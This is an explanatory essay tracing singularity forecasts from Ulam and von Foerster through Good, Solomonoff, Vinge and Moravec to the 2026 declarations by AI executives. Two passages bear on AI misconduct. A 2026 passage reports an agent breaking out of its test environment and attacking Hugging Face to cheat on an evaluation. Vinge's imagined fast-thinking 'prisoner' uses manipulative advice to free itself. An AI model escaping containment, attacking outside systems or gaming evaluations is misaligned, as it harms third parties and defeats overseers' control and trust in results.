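# Forecasts of the technological singularity and the debate over sudden or gradual AI progress, 1958 to the present

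## What forecasters meant by "the singularity" and where they disagreed

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast, or too strange, for people to forecast. Most who predict it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, though some have said that devices connecting brains to computers could too. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s, computer scientists and novelists later predicted dates for it, and in July 2026 the chief executives of two AI companies, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, said it had arrived. Forecasters have disagreed about when it will come and how quickly. They have also used the term for several different events, so two people who both predict "the singularity" may expect incompatible futures.

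### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. The first known use of the word for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam 1958), a memorial essay for the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept advancing faster, as if towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

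Ulam wrote one sentence about the singularity, after a passage on von Neumann's fear that humanity might one day lose interest in science. He gave no date and did not mention thinking machines. It is unclear whether the phrase was von Neumann's or Ulam's own.

Ulam also wrote briefly about von Neumann's record as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were right. After 1945, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately. Ulam compared his way of forecasting to analytic continuation, a mathematical technique for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. Many later singularity forecasts similarly rest on extending a curve that fits the past.

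### Three meanings

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many uses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to sort them. In an essay that year for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded, he described three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He assigned the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart to the school of "accelerating change". Its core claim is that each technological advance speeds up later ones, so people expect too little change when they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

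The "event horizon" view of the singularity, which Yudkowsky credited to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. It holds that human brains produced all technical progress for a hundred thousand years, and that the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong form of the view claims that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and to predict what a smarter mind would do, a person would have to be as smart as that mind.

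The statistician I. J. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that would follow if machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky placed himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop "goes FOOM", Yudkowsky's word for a very fast ascent, like a chain reaction in uranium. Whether a chain reaction dies out depends on how many further events each event triggers on average. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement produces a total of ten, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the process continues until something outside stops it.

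The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but the strong ones contradict one another. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 by extending a curve of computing power, which works only if the same law of growth holds before and after smarter-than-human AI appears. Vinge's strong claim is that nobody can predict what happens after that point, so nobody can know whether the law will hold. The strong explosion claim implies that it will not, because the designers would then think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and progress would no longer follow the old curve. This claim also contradicts Vinge's, because it predicts a rapid rise in intelligence that ends at the limits of physics.

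The strong event horizon claim looks the hardest of the three to defend, because someone who cannot predict how a superior mind will act may still be able to predict some outcomes. A weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the schools together into "Singularity paste", and they still do. The glossary of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, gives several definitions, including a time of very fast change and the arrival of minds that surpass human ones. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description fits the accelerating change school and differs from what Vinge and Good predicted.

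### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the confusion about dates comes from two kinds of growth that look alike on a graph. A quantity N grows exponentially when it adds a constant percentage each year:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N = N₀e^(rt)

If a quantity N grows exponentially, its doubling time is constant. At 2 percent a year, N doubles about every 35 years, whether it is a thousand or a trillion. N is finite at every future date, and no date on the curve differs in kind from any other. A forecaster who wants a singularity from an exponential therefore has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve crosses it.

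In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises with N. The simplest case is

dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N = C/(D − t)

where C is a constant and D is a fixed date. As t approaches D the denominator shrinks to nothing and N becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half of whatever time remains. With a century to go, N doubles after 50 years, again after 25 more, again after 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit inside the hundred years. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, recommends a simple check: plot 1/N against time. If growth is hyperbolic, the points fall along a straight line that reaches zero at D.

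An intelligence explosion would be exponential if the speed of improvement rose in proportion to the intelligence already reached. If the speed rose more steeply than that, the equation for growth would reach infinity at a finite date. No real population or machine can become infinite, so the equation must fail by that date.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One such date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has just passed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, gave that date for "doomsday" in a paper published in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity that day if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

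Their reasoning had a mechanism behind it. Fruit flies in a bottle compete, so crowding slows their growth. People communicate and cooperate, and the three authors likened humanity to a single player in a game against nature, a player who grows stronger with numbers. More people would then mean faster growth per person. They fitted this idea to 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and obtained

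N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 percent. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above.

The formula divides 179 billion by the number of years remaining raised to the power 0.99. At the start of 1974, 52.87 years remained. Raised to that power, this becomes 50.8, so the formula gives 3.5 billion people. At the start of 2022, 4.87 years remained, which becomes 4.79 and gives 37 billion. The table lists such values beside the years in which humanity reached each doubling, according to the mathematician Sarah Hart in *News just in* (2026).

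| Year | Actual population | Formula | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 1 billion | 0.85 billion | 0.4% |
| 1926 | 2 billion | 1.9 billion | 1.0% |
| 1974 | 4 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 8 billion | 37 billion | 20% |

The doubling before 1805 took more than 300 years, the next took 121, and the one after that took 48. Doubling times shrink this way in hyperbolic growth. The following doubling also took 48 years, as it would in exponential growth, and growth has slowed further since.

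Accounts differ on when population diverged from the formula. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) both put the divergence in the late 1970s. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found population still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. The difference between the growth rate and the total explains much of the disagreement. In the formula, the yearly growth rate passes 2 percent in 1977 and keeps climbing, while the real rate peaked around 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. But population was already well ahead of the formula by then, as the 1974 row shows, and it stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. The total therefore made the forecast look sound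 for some twenty years after the growth rate had stopped rising as the formula required.

The date passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to United Nations figures cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula had predicted that population for 2004. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin extends into 2032, but the forecast has already failed because the population fell below the predicted curve long ago. According to Cohen, the forecast was wrong because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had about five children each on average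 in 1960 and have 2.2 now, according to Hart.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), the informatics researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the doomsday paper with von Foerster, describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way to show that past data mislead when the system under study can adapt. The paper's last pages support this reading, since they call for a "peoplo-stat", a deliberate control on births, and put the necessary family size at a little above two children.

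Other passages in the paper are harder to take as a joke about extrapolation. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and that its own authors could predict it to within about ten. This convergence showed only that the same process had been at work throughout. It gave no information about how long that process would last, so it supported the forecast less strongly than it appears to.

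Later fits also gave different dates. Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052, give or take ten years, and Yakovenko at 2030, from a hyperbola that he thinks holds only after 1700. He also shows that the data only loosely determine the year. When Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, they got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all fairly close to the simple hyperbola's 1. Yakovenko replaces the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations figure is already above that, though he fitted World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower. The projections Hart cites put the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

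### Timeline and takeoff

Von Foerster's equation gave both the date of the break and the steepness of growth leading up to it. For AI these are separate questions, but later debates often treated them as one.

A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. The usual milestone is human-level AI, which can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people, though definitions vary between surveys. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A sudden ("hard" or "fast") takeoff lasts minutes to months, which is too short for society to respond. A gradual ("soft" or "slow") takeoff lasts years or longer, and weaker versions of each ability come into wide use first.

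A person can combine any view of when human-level AI will arrive with any view of how fast the takeoff will be. Someone who thinks current methods need only more computing power may expect human-level AI within five years but a gradual takeoff, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Someone who thinks AI lacks a basic idea that nobody will have for a century may expect a sudden takeoff once it is found, because the computers needed to exploit it will already be running. People who believe that AI systems will soon do all AI research at machine speed may expect an early and sudden takeoff, while those who think each advance is harder than the last may expect a late and gradual one. A person can also doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive and still have a firm opinion on how fast things would move if it did.

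If human-level AI arrived in exactly the year someone had forecast, the forecaster would deserve credit for the timeline, but that success would be little evidence of whether superintelligence was a week or twenty years away.

Yudkowsky's three schools address different questions. Accelerating change gives a timeline, and its smooth curve suggests a gradual takeoff. Kurzweil, for example, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. The strong form of the intelligence explosion is a claim about takeoff and gives no date. The event horizon is about how much anyone could know in advance about life after superintelligence, and it is compatible with any date or takeoff speed.

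## Good, Solomonoff and Vinge: machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, who named the intelligence explosion, gave a date for it four times between 1959 and 1970. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who blogged as lukeprog, counted among the idea's precursors some lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1949 on automata, machines that can build other machines. Von Neumann thought that an automaton below some critical size could make only simpler ones, but that above this size each could make something more complex than itself, so the process might become "explosive". Good added the idea that a machine cleverer than any person would be good at designing machines.

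### Good's argument, step by step

The fullest version dates from 1965. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. From there he argued roughly as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would do it better than any person.
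3. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Once this explosion began, Good wrote, people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also responded to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Such a machine, he argued, could add new equipment to itself until it had improved beyond recognition.

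Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could out-design people, but his argument needs two more premises. His definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than any human engineer, and such a machine might still find nothing to improve in its own design. The gains must also keep up from one generation to the next, or the process dies out like a chain reaction in too little uranium. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with the missing premises written out.

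Good based his case that people could build an ultraintelligent machine on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would not be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

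In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard, because a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution and our ancestors spent only the last million of them in human form. After that, a machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that.

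This is weak support, because the time evolution took to produce something is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Good's own writing also contains a counterexample. He reported that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If whales are not ultraintelligent despite having so many neurons, doubling the budget might not be enough to make a machine ultraintelligent. In a note to the 1962 essay, he allowed that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, as some businesses and countries are, though he thought such a limit unlikely.

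Good predicted the machine's design much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, made of simple units modelled on brain cells, that could use a conventional computer. It would learn from experience through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Its builders would not need a theory of meaning first, because the network would pick up meanings as it learned. It would use ordinary language fluently, translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. This description fits the language models of the 2020s fairly well, except for the tiny radio transmitters that he thought might connect the neurons.

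### Good's dates

Good's first forecast came from a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that someone would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one and the explosion would begin.

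In 1962 Good gave a single date, 1978, and raised his cost estimate to about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. In 1970 he changed his forecast to "c. 1994 ± 10", according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

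All four dates passed without the machine, and Good had used much the same reasoning each time. The failure of the 1965 forecast alone would not count for much, because it said only that the machine was "more probable than not", and forecasts like that should be wrong fairly often. Good was also too optimistic about hardware. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, a speed that ordinary processors reached around 2000.

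The 1959 report also contains an early argument for a sudden takeoff. Good thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having many excellent ones. He especially valued AI programs for ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

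Good's premise about usefulness turned out to be wrong. Programs that translated text, recognised faces or completed a programmer's code were being sold long before anyone thought AI was close to human level. By Good's reasoning, this suggests a longer transition than he feared.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Twenty years after Good described his explosion without an equation, Ray Solomonoff supplied one. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts that he attended the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, and that in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of how to predict from data. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) laid out seven milestones, the first of which had already happened.

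| Milestone | What it is | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1986 to 2035, more likely 1987 to 2010 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | As little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near human level in chosen fields, such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
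| F | Ability close to that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that ability | About 11 years after F |

He considered the general theory the bottleneck. Too few people worked on it, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, was drawing graduate students away. He thought the theory was more likely to take 2 to 25 years than the full fifty, which would put human-level problem solving between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. If it did take fifty years, the date would be about 2050.

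### The growth equation

The last two milestones come from a calculation. In 1985 the cost of computing halved every four years or so, and the people responsible for this were, at most, several thousand scientists and engineers. Solomonoff asked what would happen once machines could join them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Let R be yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 buys as much research ability in a year, at starting prices, as the whole human community has. Then

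dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173

By the upper equation, money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the lower one, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. With c = 1 the price halves every four years, as it did in 1985, and with c = 2 it halves every two. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

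When c is large, the c² term dominates, and growth follows the hyperbola of von Foerster's doomsday forecast. With any spending at all, c reaches infinity at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". He calculated that it would come after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. (An exact solution makes each of these about a tenth of a year shorter.) Even a tenfold cut in spending can delay the infinity point by no more than 13 years or so, because ordinary progress makes computing ten times cheaper in that time.

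Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines, enough to match the human community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year, a tenth of that price (R = 0.1), the infinity point would arrive 11 years later, in about 2036. In an afterthought, he said that his cost for a brain might be three to ten times too low, and that the number of machines needed might be too high by at least as much.

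Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result. He called it "a bit high" and wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid. Instead, he expected a research community at least a hundred times the size of the existing one. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

### The halving series

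A simpler sum shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose that machines do the research and that they take two years to double their own speed. At twice the speed, the same amount of work takes them one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit inside it. After ten of them the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start. Less than a day and a half of the four years is left, and the next doubling is due in 17 hours.

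The four-year figure assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each instead takes d times as much as the one before, it lasts d/2 times as long, and for d below 2 all the doublings together take 4/(2 − d) years. This gives four years when d = 1 and eight when d = 1.5. When d = 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is merely exponential. When d is greater than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Whether the total time is finite therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Solomonoff's equations leave out.

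The series also assumes that only thinking takes time. Faster machines need new chips, and nobody can redesign, manufacture and install a generation of chips in 17 hours. Solomonoff identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but had only faith, based on past performance, that others would follow.

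Language models have long been able to read almost any English text, one of Solomonoff's milestones. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems in mathematics. In mathematics at least, Milestone E has arrived around the late end of the range Solomonoff thought likelier, a good result for a forecast made in 1985. Engineers got there by training ever larger neural networks, without the general theory of problem solving that he thought had to come first.

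### Vinge's singularity

Good and Solomonoff wrote mainly for specialists. Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought the idea to a wider public under the name still used today, the "technological singularity". In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He had reasoned that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative drive would no longer come from people, so they could not know what would follow. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, where he complained that a writer setting a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for readers to understand the world.

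Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge gave the argument a date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network might "wake up", together with its users; the links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident in the forecast. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building pure AI, and that the internet might reach greater-than-human intelligence first, but AI has so far advanced the furthest.

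All the routes except biology depended on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because of that trend. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for the past three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

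Vinge's evidence for the window was looser than its dates suggest. He cited a 1992 workshop at which most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the hardware might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so it would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. If hardware had matched the brain only at the late end of Moravec's range, the singularity would have come after the window.

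He later became warier of the method. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised an audience of software people not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", but to work out several scenarios. He still thought the singularity was the most likely scenario that was not a disaster.

### Speed and quality

Vinge expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and to surprise perhaps even the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He thought the human era would be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and could describe what would happen then only by analogy with the rise of humankind among the animals.

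In 1993 Vinge considered this speed probable. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (September 2005), he compared a hard takeoff with a soft one. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, while people might disagree about when a soft one began and ended. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff and very few about a hard one.

The 1993 essay also draws a distinction missing from the halving series, between "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Vinge asked his readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind was a better way to predict life after the singularity.

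This limits what the halving series can prove, since its machines gain only speed. A machine that starts at the level of a good engineer becomes the equivalent of a good engineer with an enormous amount of time, which may or may not be enough to produce a better kind of mind. Speed alone could still be dangerous. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that one hour for them is more than a century for the prisoner. He argued that over years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He did not think laws would prevent any of this, because automation brings such an advantage that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

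### Signs that it would not happen

Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. In 1993 he wrote that the brain might be far more powerful than people supposed, or that the philosophical arguments against thinking machines might be sound. In either case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designing new chips would have become too complex to automate. People would have very powerful machines, but the machines would never become intelligent.

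Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, extended the list and called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, people still write software with the old engineering methods. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and their owners abandon them. Demand for faster chips then falls because nobody can use them properly, and manufacturers slow down even though they have not reached a physical limit. By 2040, the singularity has not happened, and old programmers in retirement homes are asking where it is.

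This has not happened. Demand for advanced chips is very strong, and AI now writes a great deal of software. That rules out one way Vinge could have been wrong, but doesn't show that he was right.

### The declarations of 2026

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, said that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, more cautiously placed humanity in its "foothills". Kahn notes that even Stripe's letter described the term as "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

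In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most detailed case that the singularity had begun. He said that the year had brought convincing evidence of it, in a speech published in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He took his definition from Vinge, quoting the 1993 essay on how much faster progress will be when greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Clark reported that AI systems had supplied core ideas for solving old mathematical problems, that researchers had used them to design viruses from scratch and find candidate drugs, and that AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself. He also said that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark acknowledged his interest in the matter, calling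 himself both a narrator of events in AI and one of the people causing them.

A week before Altman's remark became public, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group did not consider this a singularity, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. Jackson said a real one would involve AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez also objects to how loosely Altman uses the word. Altman's singularity begins gradually, while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, so the claim is very hard to refute because anyone can treat each new ability as further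 proof that it has arrived.

Vinge defined the singularity more narrowly. He wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was its essence, and that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress becoming very fast. In 2007 Vinge's criterion was minds that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Clark spoke of first signs that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and of a coming speed-up that people will find disorienting, but he did not claim that any current system meets Vinge's criterion. Although Clark quoted Vinge, he described something closer to what Ulam remembered von Neumann saying.

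Clark's evidence fits better with the signs Vinge expected before the singularity. In his 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level work and that radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. Both trends are easy to recognise in 2026, and outside evaluators have measured an acceleration in AI development.

The timing of the declarations does not fit a hard takeoff. Eleven months after the date the Collisons chose, people still run the AI companies, and Stripe's evidence for the singularity consists of business figures, such as a 50 percent rise in new sign-ups over a year. A soft takeoff remains possible. Vinge said that people might argue about when one began, as they are doing now, but they would argue just as much if the declarations were premature.

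When friends asked whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) answered that he still expected it between 2005 and 2030, a range that ends four years from now.

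## Moravec and Kurzweil: dates from the growth of computing power

Vinge took his estimate of when hardware would match the brain from Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, then extended the trend of falling computing prices to predict when people could afford that much. Ray Kurzweil used the same method to reach the best-known dates in the field, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

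### Moravec's calculation

In the 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to give a robot sight. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and lacked only the right theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that finding that theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's own work convinced him that the computers were about a million times too slow. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), his program needed hours to match the views from a robot's two eyes, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second.

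Moravec gave the fullest version of his calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job.

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. That makes ten million detections a second.
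2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS of computing power, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

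The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI because, like Bowden in 1962, he saw no point in using a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore tried to predict the year when that much computing power would cost about $1,000.

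If a cheap computer of 1998 ran at about 100 MIPS, it would have to become a million times faster to match a human brain, which takes 20 doublings. Moravec's chart of computer prices since 1900 showed the doubling time falling from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1998, 20 doublings would end in 2018 if each took 12 months, in 2028 if each took 18 months, and in 2038 if each took two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would have the power of a brain before 2030.

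### From 1988 to 1998

Moravec had made two earlier estimates, and the brain became ten times more powerful each time he returned to it.

| When he made it | Operations per second to match a brain | When the hardware would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a crash programme costing billions of dollars |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer, by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer |
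| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer |

Moravec based his first estimate on a comparison of switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he began using the retina, scaling up from it by the number of neurons. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold, which should have delayed the date by the time it takes computing power to double three or four times. But the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected, so his date for personal computers hardly moved.

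Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI, though people sometimes quote it as his date for human-level AI itself. The forecast came true early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, the machine had as much computing power as a human brain, but nobody could make it think like a person. Moravec had raised his estimate by then, so he could still say that the machine fell short.

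Hardware also reached the 1998 target roughly on time. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999, does about 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. The comparison is loose, because a graphics card does many simple calculations in parallel and Moravec was thinking of a general-purpose processor.

Moravec expected the machines' abilities to arrive later than the hardware. In the preface he predicted that $1,000 computers would have humanlike competence in forty years, or about 2038. Four generations of robots would come first, a decade apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. This is a gradual takeoff, or at least a gradual approach to one. He compared progress to a flood rising over a landscape. The water had covered arithmetic long ago and was reaching chess and theorem proving, but the peaks, such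 as social interaction and hand-eye coordination, would stay dry for up to another half century.

### Whether computing power sets the pace

A hardware forecast can date the arrival of AI only if the software is ready at about the same time. Moravec cited the field's history as evidence that it would be. From 1960 to 1990, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but progress in AI was poor. The typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, because researchers had moved from shared mainframes to cheaper machines of their own. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

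The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that if computing power set the pace, a government could, oddly, speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers succeed in year 20, while ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, have enough computing power by year 14. He doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. He thus conceded that research effort matters as well as hardware, but he had no estimate of how much effort human-level AI would need.

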